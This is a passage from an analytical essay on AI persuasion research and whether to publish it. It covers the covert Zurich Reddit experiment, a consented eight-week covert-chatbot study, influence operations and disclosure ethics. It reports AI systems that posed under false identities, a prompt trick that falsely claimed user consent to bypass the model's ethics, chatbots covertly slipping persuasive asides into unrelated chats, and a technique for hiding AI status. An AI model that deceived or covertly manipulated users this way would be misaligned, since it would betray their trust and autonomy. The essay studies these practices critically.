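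The missing posts are a bigger problem. People who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts than people who had just awarded a delta. If so, dropping deleted posts would make the AI look more successful than it was. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%, which is roughly half the rate in the 478 posts. The totals may include trial runs or follow-up replies, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the headline figure depends heavily on which posts the researchers kept.

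The invented identities make the result harder to interpret. A human who argues honestly can't claim to be a trauma counsellor on one post and a veteran on the next. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from lying about its identity, which people can also do. Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure whether comments with false identities won more deltas, so it is unknown how much the lies contributed.

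A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. It can mean that the poster changed their mind completely or only conceded a minor point, and the researchers did not ask anyone later whether the change had lasted. The experiment shows that AI can pass as human and win arguments in a forum where people invite strangers to argue with them. The results may not apply to voters, few of whom seek out people to change their minds.

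### Consent and the danger of the findings

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024 and considered this study exceptionally challenging. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it, as Retraction Watch later reported. In their abstract they wrote only that the committee had approved the study. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators also accused the researchers of switching from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones it hadn't.

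The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The researchers argued in their defence that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious actor would not warn them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They apologised for the disruption but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

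The moderators replied that there was plenty of research on manipulation by language models, and that none of it required experimenting on people without their consent. They had helped other researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. This method is safer, but it can't show how a live poster would respond to a new argument, so it only partly answers the researchers' point.

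In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says research without consent is sometimes acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A community's representatives should give permission, as a head teacher would for a study in a school. Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably meant the Zurich experiment was not low-risk, though she admits that a committee might not have foreseen it.

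The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands. By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university said the decision was their own.

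The moderators wanted the results suppressed because they believed publication would encourage more intrusions. They argued that researchers "should have a disincentive to violating communities in this way", according to BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. This was an objection to how the research was done rather than to the danger of its findings, so it would be just as strong if the researchers had found that AI persuades nobody. Consent from every participant would not have made the findings any less useful to a propagandist.

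The decision did very little to keep the method secret. The abstract, which includes a diagram of the whole procedure, was already circulating, and Retraction Watch put a copy online after the researchers withdrew theirs. The AI comments and some of the prompts are also public, and Jaidka and Ahmed have released a labelled dataset of the comments. The prompt for guessing people's characteristics contains a trick that a manipulator could copy immediately. In it, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

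Without the full paper, the public lacked the details needed to check the comparison with humans. But four months later, Horizons was still reporting that the AI had been three to six times as successful as humans.

It is harder to judge whether the disincentive worked. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and prior coordination with online communities, and that Reddit improved its detection software. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, condemned the experiment but defended field experiments in general. Banning them would leave the public dependent on laboratory studies and on whatever companies choose to reveal about their own products.

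### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) showed that a field experiment on covert persuasion can be done with consent. Kalla also studied deep canvassing. The team built a general-purpose chatbot similar to ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information but did not know on what subject.

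Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version that covertly argued against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

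The researchers instructed the covert chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the sentences fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money. An AI company might also want to promote it, since people in the industry have proposed it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

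After eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also converted these results into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion gained 1 percentage point for the side the chatbot argued, and the open conversation gained 21. The 1-point gain has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

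### Why one conversation had a larger effect

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the covert message. After five weeks only a third had seen it, so the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest, along with suggestions for conversations about money. They estimate that reaching 60% of participants without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

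But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the message because of the experiment was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

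The timing of the surveys may explain another part. Participants answered questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. For people whose conversations had offered an opening for the message in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, twice as large again. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers made it after seeing the data and because it depends on what people happened to discuss.

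The rest of the gap probably comes from the message. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one. A person asking for help with a household budget is unlikely to think hard about an aside on economic policy.

The chatbot could persuade people when it had their attention. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to favour social media in some of the conversations. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

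This also helps reconcile the covert chatbot's failure with the Zurich result. The Reddit accounts used false identities, but they argued openly and at length with people who wanted to hear an argument. The covert chatbot was open about being an AI, but it could hide its aim only by saying very little. A false identity may therefore reduce a manipulator's persuasive power less than a concealed aim does.

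The chatbot could more easily make a covert case for basic income than against it, and it moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations but supporters by only 0.022. In the open conversation supporters moved further than opponents, so the advantage depended on the format and had little to do with which side is right.

### What the eight-week experiment cannot show

Nobody knows how long the 21-point effect lasted. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the British experiments, the effect of a conversation shrank by more than half within a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation would still be far ahead, but the lasting difference would be smaller than 21 to 1.

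The researchers made covert persuasion easier in some ways than it would be in practice. They paid people to use the chatbot often, added features that steered users towards economics, and chose a subject on which people change their minds easily. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election.

Other design choices may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the models had no extra persuasion training. Participants knew they were in a study and had used the chatbot for only a month before the covert arguments began, whereas some people have relied on the same commercial chatbot for years. The experiment also did not test what happens when a company slants its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once, or leaves out inconvenient facts when users ask about politics. Such methods could influence people without the chatbot raising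 a subject uninvited.

Even with the restrained version, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not use it less during the experiment, and they trusted it as much as the control group did. A company might consider these drawbacks tolerable.

Velez and colleagues published their covert instruction in full. This gives would-be manipulators little help, because only someone who controls a chatbot can use the instruction, and that person could write a similar one in an afternoon. The team spent two days refining theirs, mainly to make it work equally often for both sides. Their results are more useful for defence. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes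 in its answers.

### Influence operations

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This is the most conspicuous recent case of a chatbot pushing a political claim, but users noticed at once, and it does not appear to have been effective. The episode shows that a change to one product can reach a huge audience immediately, but also that a chatbot's political agenda is easy to detect when it raises politics in every conversation.

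Most known operations work through fake accounts. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on social media for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and to choose when each persona should like, share or reply to other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts linked to several covert operations, some of them probably Chinese, and that most of the operations had attracted little genuine engagement.

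In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents describing a more ambitious effort by GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and developed a system that would monitor online debate, profile people and generate posts to suit them. The researchers linked its work to Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or building psychological profiles. Like Cambridge Analytica's brochures, the documents are better evidence of what the company hoped to sell than of how many people it persuaded.

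These operations show little sign of having depended on published persuasion research. Anthropic and OpenAI described people using AI to write, translate and manage accounts, which requires no knowledge of psychology. GoLaxy's alleged profiling is closer to the research on psychological targeting, but Cambridge Analytica had already made that idea famous. The later experiments would have given an operator reason to shift effort from profiling people to supplying facts.

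AI companies' reports provide limited evidence of whether covert persuasion works. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers asked for and count likes and replies, but they don't know whether the posts changed readers' beliefs. They are also more likely to catch clumsy operators than careful ones, and they can't observe anyone who runs an open model on their own computers.

### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

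Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could beat champion debaters in their contests. Campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to the technology, but the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence they are using it to great effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests this is because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are paying attention.

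Costs support Simon's point. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter using a language model, compared with $100 using traditional methods. Generating the conversation costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on reaching people. A saving of a quarter to a half is substantial, but far smaller than the price of the AI alone would suggest.

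Conversations about elections are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than average, and such people tend to have firmer opinions.

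Olejnik (2026), however, argues in *Weaponising AI* that AI persuasion is already affecting electoral politics, because models can generate large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. He says automation lets small groups run continuous campaigns that only well-funded states could once afford. This is a reasonable account of what is now possible, but producing messages cheaply does not mean that anybody reads them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) sides with Simon and Tadepalli, but less confidently. Linch thinks AI is probably not better than professionals at persuasion in the real world, and that people understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its skill at mathematics or hacking.

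A successful covert operation would try to leave no evidence. The Zurich experiment is the best support for this point. Its accounts argued for four months with people who enjoy finding flaws in what others write, and the researchers reported that no user ever suspected AI. The public learned about the accounts only because the researchers disclosed them.

Reddit's software was better than its users at detecting the accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts, which could still post comments that nobody else saw. The other 13 stayed active. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why, if Reddit could detect the accounts during the study, it waited for the moderators to complain before banning them. A malicious operator could expect similar losses and would open more accounts.

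Small effects are hard to detect, which is another reason not to read much into the lack of evidence. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final analysis, a control group and complete records of what the chatbot had written, and they still couldn't distinguish a 1-point change in votes from zero. Observers of a real election have no control group, so an operation that moved opinion by 1 point would be almost impossible to detect from the result. Tadepalli's argument therefore counts against large effects but gives little reason to rule out small ones.

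Small effects can decide close votes, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 30% of voters use the same chatbot, half of them already support the candidate it covertly favours, and it wins over an extra 1% of the other half. The chatbot would then change 0.15% of all votes and move the margin by 0.3 percentage points. That would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, when 537 votes decided the presidency, but it would reverse very few elections. The 1% is also a generous assumption, since it comes from an issue on which people are unusually easy to persuade.

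Only a company with a very popular chatbot, or someone who secretly gained control of one, could attempt this. A foreign propagandist with a few hundred fake accounts reaches far fewer people and has to compete with everyone else posting about the election. The eight-week experiment is more reassuring about chatbot companies than about fake accounts, because the people who run fake accounts can argue as forcefully as they like without losing customers.

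## Whether to publish persuasion techniques

None of the researchers in these cases withheld a main finding because it was dangerous. The Zurich team decided not to publish because of concerns about consent. Hackenburg and colleagues published their results but held back most of the conversations, while PersuasionForGood released everything. Persuasion researchers have no shared rule for these decisions, and many papers address the problem in a few sentences.

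*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of why language models persuade people, acknowledges that developers could use its findings to train models for harmful persuasion and advises "against such efforts". This advice won't deter anyone who was already planning to train such models. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations on feminism, gives a better reason for publishing. It develops a way to separate real argument from mere agreeableness, and describes this method as mainly for diagnosing hidden influence, not enhancing it.

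A tool that measures influence can often be used to increase it. In *The Persuasion Engine*, a University of Groningen teaching exercise, a fictional researcher has software that detects manipulative speech to protect people from scams. A political consultancy offers to pay well for a licence to use it to make campaign speeches more persuasive. The scenario is realistic, because the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained only predicted how persuasive a reply would be, yet a chatbot that sent the highest-scoring reply was more persuasive.

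### Information hazards

Advocates of restraint take much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. LaCour's results on canvassing would not count because he invented them, although campaigners acted on them.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The nearest equivalent in persuasion research is a large set of conversations, each labeled with how much it changed someone's opinion. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out alone. "Tell the chatbot to use facts and evidence" is one example, and withholding the data does not stop it from spreading.

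An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially powerful idea, even one that is already public. It is the best reason to think that publishing familiar techniques can do harm. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the effective ones, and a list of the best saves him the search. Specialists already knew all eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, but the ranking was new. A propagandist who had been paying for emotional stories could learn from it to switch to statistics.

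However, Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He does not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he thinks the best response to them is often to do nothing. Knowledge may be so beneficial that society invests too little in it even after counting the harm. His categories help researchers notice a risk, but they don't show that restraint does more good than harm.

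Bostrom mentions putting less effort into discovering dangerous information as a milder alternative to secrecy. A researcher can measure how persuasive existing chatbots are without building a more persuasive one. AISI had a reason to go further, since safeguards designed only for current products might fail against future ones. But a team that wants to make a system more persuasive should have to explain what it will learn that it couldn't learn from an ordinary model. Bostrom notes that scholars tend to favour their own field, which is a reason to include outsiders in deciding whether the work goes ahead.

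### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most researchers are cautious, a single incautious one can publish a persuasion technique. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, makes publication too likely even when everyone means well.

Suppose several teams discover the same technique, and each will publish if it thinks publication would do more good than harm. Call the true value of publication V, which is negative if publication does more harm. Each team's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that any one team wrongly judges a harmful publication to be good is

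p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N teams does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single team publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one team publishes rises to about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten. This happens even though no team in the model is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. The more teams there are, the further that team's estimate is likely to be from the truth.

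Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. A team can assume that it is the most optimistic and raise its standard for publishing. In one version of their model with four teams, each should publish only if it estimates the value of doing so at 1 or more, rather than above zero. Teams can also discuss the decision, vote on it, or imagine how a vote would go. Biologists have done something similar. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for this danger.

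The main objection is that much of history's progress has come from people who defied their colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that some extra boldness was useful when scientists were too deferential to authority, but that science now rewards people for being original and for being first.

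The unilateralist's curse affects simple findings in persuasion research more than large datasets. Any team that makes a simple finding can publish it, so one cautious team achieves little by keeping quiet. But a set of 77,000 conversations belongs to the team that paid for it, and nobody else can release a similar set without repeating most of the expense. Researchers therefore have the most control over data, and withholding data also does the most to hinder a propagandist.

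The curse can also work in reverse. If an ethics committee, a university and a journal can each block a paper, the most fearful of them decides, and too little research appears. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Giving more people a veto to counter the curse could replace a bias toward publishing with a bias against it.

### What secrecy would cost

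The usual argument for openness is that advertisers, campaigns and governments already know a great deal about persuasion and can test it in private. Anyone can buy some techniques as a service. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how to influence AI search, in which a chatbot searches the web and cites sources in its answers. When they posted about a concept they had made up, eight of ten AI-search platforms cited their posts within seven days. They then paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts, and one platform cited the material within an hour.

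This experiment was about influencing software, not people, but Liu and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish. One of their reasons for publishing was that the technique was already on sale. This is a good argument for publishing the basic method, since anyone with $14 can buy it without reading a security paper. It is less convincing as an argument for publishing their measurements of which websites each platform tends to cite, because a single purchase doesn't show that every marketing company already has that information.

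But private testing doesn't give all attackers the same knowledge. Publication helps small-time swindlers, as well as teachers, journalists and voters, catch up with large advertisers and intelligence agencies.

If persuasion techniques were kept secret, the public would know the least about them. Bostrom takes the hazards of information seriously, but he observes that restrictions on it have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them and so, unsurprisingly, consider publication dangerous. An AI company that knew its chatbot could shift opinions would have commercial reasons to call that knowledge too sensitive to share.

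Advocates of restraint can reply that the public needs to know what the research found, not how to reproduce the techniques. Voters can learn that chatbots persuade by making a large number of claims, many of them wrong, without seeing the conversations that worked best. The ineffective pop-up warnings about microtargeting also suggest that knowing about a technique offers little protection by itself. Public knowledge probably helps more indirectly, by allowing people to demand rules and regulators to write sensible ones.

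Those regulators need evidence from published experiments, without which a legislature might restrict personal profiling and overlook chatbots that persuade without profiling. Researchers could brief officials confidentially, and AISI's researchers already work for a government, but a minister who restricts political chatbots will have to defend the decision in public, and companies can dismiss evidence that nobody outside government has seen.

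Openness also exposes mistakes and fraud. Broockman and Kalla found LaCour's fraud because they could download his data. Advocates of restraint may suggest giving data only to approved researchers, who could still check results. But if researchers controlled access to their own data, a fraudulent one could refuse anyone who looked likely to find the fraud, and an honest one might be reluctant to help a rival. It would be better for an independent archive to decide who gets access.

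The case for withholding particular materials is therefore stronger than the case for withholding findings. Advertisers' private knowledge and the needs of public debate and regulation are mostly reasons to publish findings. Only the need to catch errors clearly requires raw data, and a suitable archive could meet most of that need without making the data public.

### When disclosure favours defenders

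Computer security researchers have long argued about similar questions. They commonly tell a software company about a flaw, give it time to write a patch, and then publish. This often favours defenders, because the company can write one patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion although it may not hold in their own field.

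According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publishing research helps attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or got it from one another, or if they lack the skill to use it. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, have the resources to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and they can easily spread it to everyone who needs it.

Persuasion techniques take little skill to use. A dangerous result in virology is useless without a laboratory, whereas anyone can paste a paragraph of instructions into a chatbot. But a technique that simple is usually also easy to discover. The worrying findings are those that are easy to use but hard to guess. A possible example is the sentence that Gressel and colleagues used to stop their models from revealing that they were AI.

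The biggest difference from software is that weaknesses in society can be much harder to fix, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. The human mind has no equivalent of a software update. A complete fix might not even be desirable, because most persuasion techniques exploit useful habits. For example, people who stopped trusting detailed, factual answers would be harder to deceive, but they would also learn less from accurate ones.

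This is a strong argument for restraint, but defenders can protect people without changing their minds, by changing the systems that persuaders use. OpenAI made a model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment however convincing the scammer was. These measures are like software patches, because one company can apply them for all its customers, though not for people who run open models themselves. So publication favours defenders most when the weakness is in a product that somebody maintains.

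### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on two of these factors. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a propagandist sends false messages to a million people, and a new technique would mislead 10,000 more of them than his usual methods do. If researchers publish the technique, he will learn it, but defenders will too, and they can teach people to resist it, which halves its effect on those they teach. If researchers keep it secret, defenders do nothing, and the propagandist might still discover it himself.

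| Chance he finds it anyway | Share of audience defenders reach | Extra people misled if secret | Extra people misled if published | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3,000 | 9,500 | Secrecy |
| 30% | 90% | 3,000 | 5,500 | Secrecy |
| 90% | 10% | 9,000 | 9,500 | Secrecy, narrowly |
| 90% | 90% | 9,000 | 5,500 | Publication |

The figures for secrecy are averages, so a 30% chance of misleading 10,000 people counts as 3,000 people misled. If defenders can reach 10% of the audience, publication is better only when the propagandist has more than a 95% chance of finding the technique anyway. If they can reach 90%, the threshold falls to 55%.

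Publication would look better if the lesson also protected people against older tricks. Suppose the propagandist's usual methods already mislead 50,000 people, and the lesson reaches 90% of them and protects a tenth of those it reaches. That is another 4,500 people protected, which reduces the net harm from publication in the second row from 5,500 people to 1,000 and makes publication the better choice. An inoculation lesson might well have this wider benefit, because it usually covers techniques that propagandists have used for years.

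The example also assumes that defenders can learn the technique only from a publication that the propagandist reads too. If the researchers warned defenders privately and the defenders still reached 90% of the audience, an average of 1,650 people would be misled when the propagandist had a 30% chance of finding the technique, and 4,950 when he had a 90% chance. Both figures are lower than for secrecy or publication. But private warnings can't teach the public, so this is realistic only when defenders can build the protection into a product.

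Although real decisions involve more than one propagandist and research has benefits beyond defence, the example is still useful for comparing materials. Propagandists are almost certain to discover on their own that a chatbot becomes more persuasive when told to use facts, so publishing that finding does little harm even if defenders reach few people. They are much less likely to assemble tens of thousands of conversations with measured effects, and most defenders would gain little more from having these conversations than from reading a summary.

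### Between full release and secrecy

At one extreme, some researchers release a working system. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, in which teams of AI agents research and deliver both sides of a competitive debate. The researchers published all the code and encouraged readers to run it at home. An AI judge gave the system the win in 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by humans, and five debate coaches rated its arguments above human ones. But school policy debate has its own elaborate rules, and no experiment tested whether DeepDebater changes ordinary people's minds, so the release may give a propagandist nothing that a standard chatbot doesn't.

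The most common compromise is to publish findings and withhold tools. This works if the tool is hard to rebuild, like a judge trained on thousands of conversations. It works badly for a prompt, because someone who has read a description of what the prompt does can usually write another. Liu and colleagues withheld the templates for their posts, but a competent marketer could soon write similar ones.

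Vetted access, which Guo and colleagues chose for their database and prompts on misinformation, keeps materials available for checking and further research. But the gatekeeper has to judge strangers' intentions, and each approved applicant could leak the files, so the unilateralist's curse applies again as the list grows. Vetting is therefore more useful for a large dataset that a few specialists need than for something thousands of teachers could use.

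Warning companies before publication is the practice closest to that of computer security. Liu and colleagues told those affected about the weaknesses they had found in AI search, and Gressel and colleagues did the same with their romance-baiting agent. A warning is useful only if the recipient can fix something. An AI company can retrain a model to resist a particular instruction, but researchers who discover that frightening stories persuade voters have nobody to warn. A warning also needs a deadline, or a company could delay publication indefinitely by saying it was still working on the problem.

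Researchers can also test a defence alongside the attack, as Guo and colleagues did. This doesn't restrict anyone's access, but it lets researchers measure the balance between the two instead of guessing. They should report how well the defensive lesson works and how many people they could realistically reach with it.

Another compromise is staged release, which OpenAI tried with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 the company announced the model but released only a version about a twelfth the size, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount, outsiders had replicated the full model.

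OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could conclude that the delay had been pointless, and supporters that it had given people time to study the smaller versions and develop ways of detecting machine-written text. Neither view can be confirmed, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The episode does show that withholding an expensive model can delay others by months, but not much longer once they know such a model is possible. Staged release would also suit a trained persuasion model or judge, but not a finding that can be stated in one sentence.

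### Whether dual-use rules cover persuasion research

Biologists don't have to make all these decisions alone, because governments have written rules for research that could help someone make a weapon. The current United States policy, dated 20 July 2026, is based on the position that some life sciences research is so risky that nobody should do it anywhere (United States Government, 2026). It replaced a 2024 policy on "dual use research of concern", according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* from ASPR, the federal office responsible for preparing for health emergencies.

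In practice, the new policy doesn't cover persuasion research. It defines life sciences research as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products, including all applications of biology, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*. A very literal reading could include psychology, since humans are living organisms. But the policy targets only two kinds of research. One is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a persuasive message is not a biological agent. The other is life sciences research in foreign countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern, where the concern is who does the work and where.

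Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, under the policy, a group from several agencies will monitor AI where it overlaps with biology, including biological research done by computer simulation. A chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories about vaccines would not fall under this monitoring just because its subject is medical.

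Extending these rules to persuasion would be difficult. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that they apply to federally supported research, while privately funded work is left for a working group to consider. Much testing of persuasive messages happens inside companies, which such a rule would not cover. The American Society for Microbiology has objected that the policy defines its categories too broadly and will impede work on infectious diseases. Dangerous persuasion would be even harder to define, since the same experiment may help both a health campaign and a fraudster.

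American ethics boards review experiments on people under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule, which protects the participants. Under this rule, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks. A board can therefore object if an experiment might leave its participants believing a falsehood, but it has no mandate to consider whether a propagandist could use the results on millions of other people.

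European guidance is broader. The European Commission asks applicants for research funding to consider whether others could misuse their work. Its examples include social and behavioural profiling technologies that could be used to stigmatise, discriminate against, harass or intimidate people. The guidance could therefore cover a project on predicting personality from social media. It applies less clearly to a study of which arguments persuade people in general, because such a study involves no profiling. It also affects only projects that seek European Union funding.

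In Germany, recommendations on security-relevant research apply to every discipline. They come from a joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, and ask researchers to consider whether others could directly misuse their results to cause serious harm, including harm to people's freedom and peaceful coexistence. Many universities and institutes have set up their own committees to advise on such cases. The system relies mainly on scientists regulating themselves, so a German psychologist with a new persuasion technique could get advice on whether to publish it, but usually only by asking for it.

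## Company policies and laws against manipulation

Companies and governments can restrict how people use a persuasion technique even when it is too widely known to keep secret. AI companies can test their models for manipulation and forbid customers from using them to manipulate people. Governments can make such manipulation illegal.

### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy for assessing dangerous abilities in its models, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now deals with persuasion by describing in its Model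 Spec how its models should behave, limiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating misuse.

The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. But an election result or a transfer of someone's savings is much harder to reverse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that several critics thought the change was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks it studies but does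 not yet track. An anonymous safety researcher from outside the company defended the decision. He said persuasion is a vaguer risk than a biological attack and hard to test before release, so it was reasonable to handle it through the terms of service.

The point about testing is weaker now that Hackenburg and colleagues have measured how persuasive 19 models are. But a persuasion score is little help in assessing influence operations, which have mostly failed because few people saw their posts. Monitoring customers is better suited to these operations, though OpenAI can act only after the misuse has begun, and only against its own customers.

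OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI has therefore not said how manipulative a model would have to be before the company held it back. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, recorded no change to the framework's text, only a new featured article on its web page.

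### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company must then show that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model to the public.

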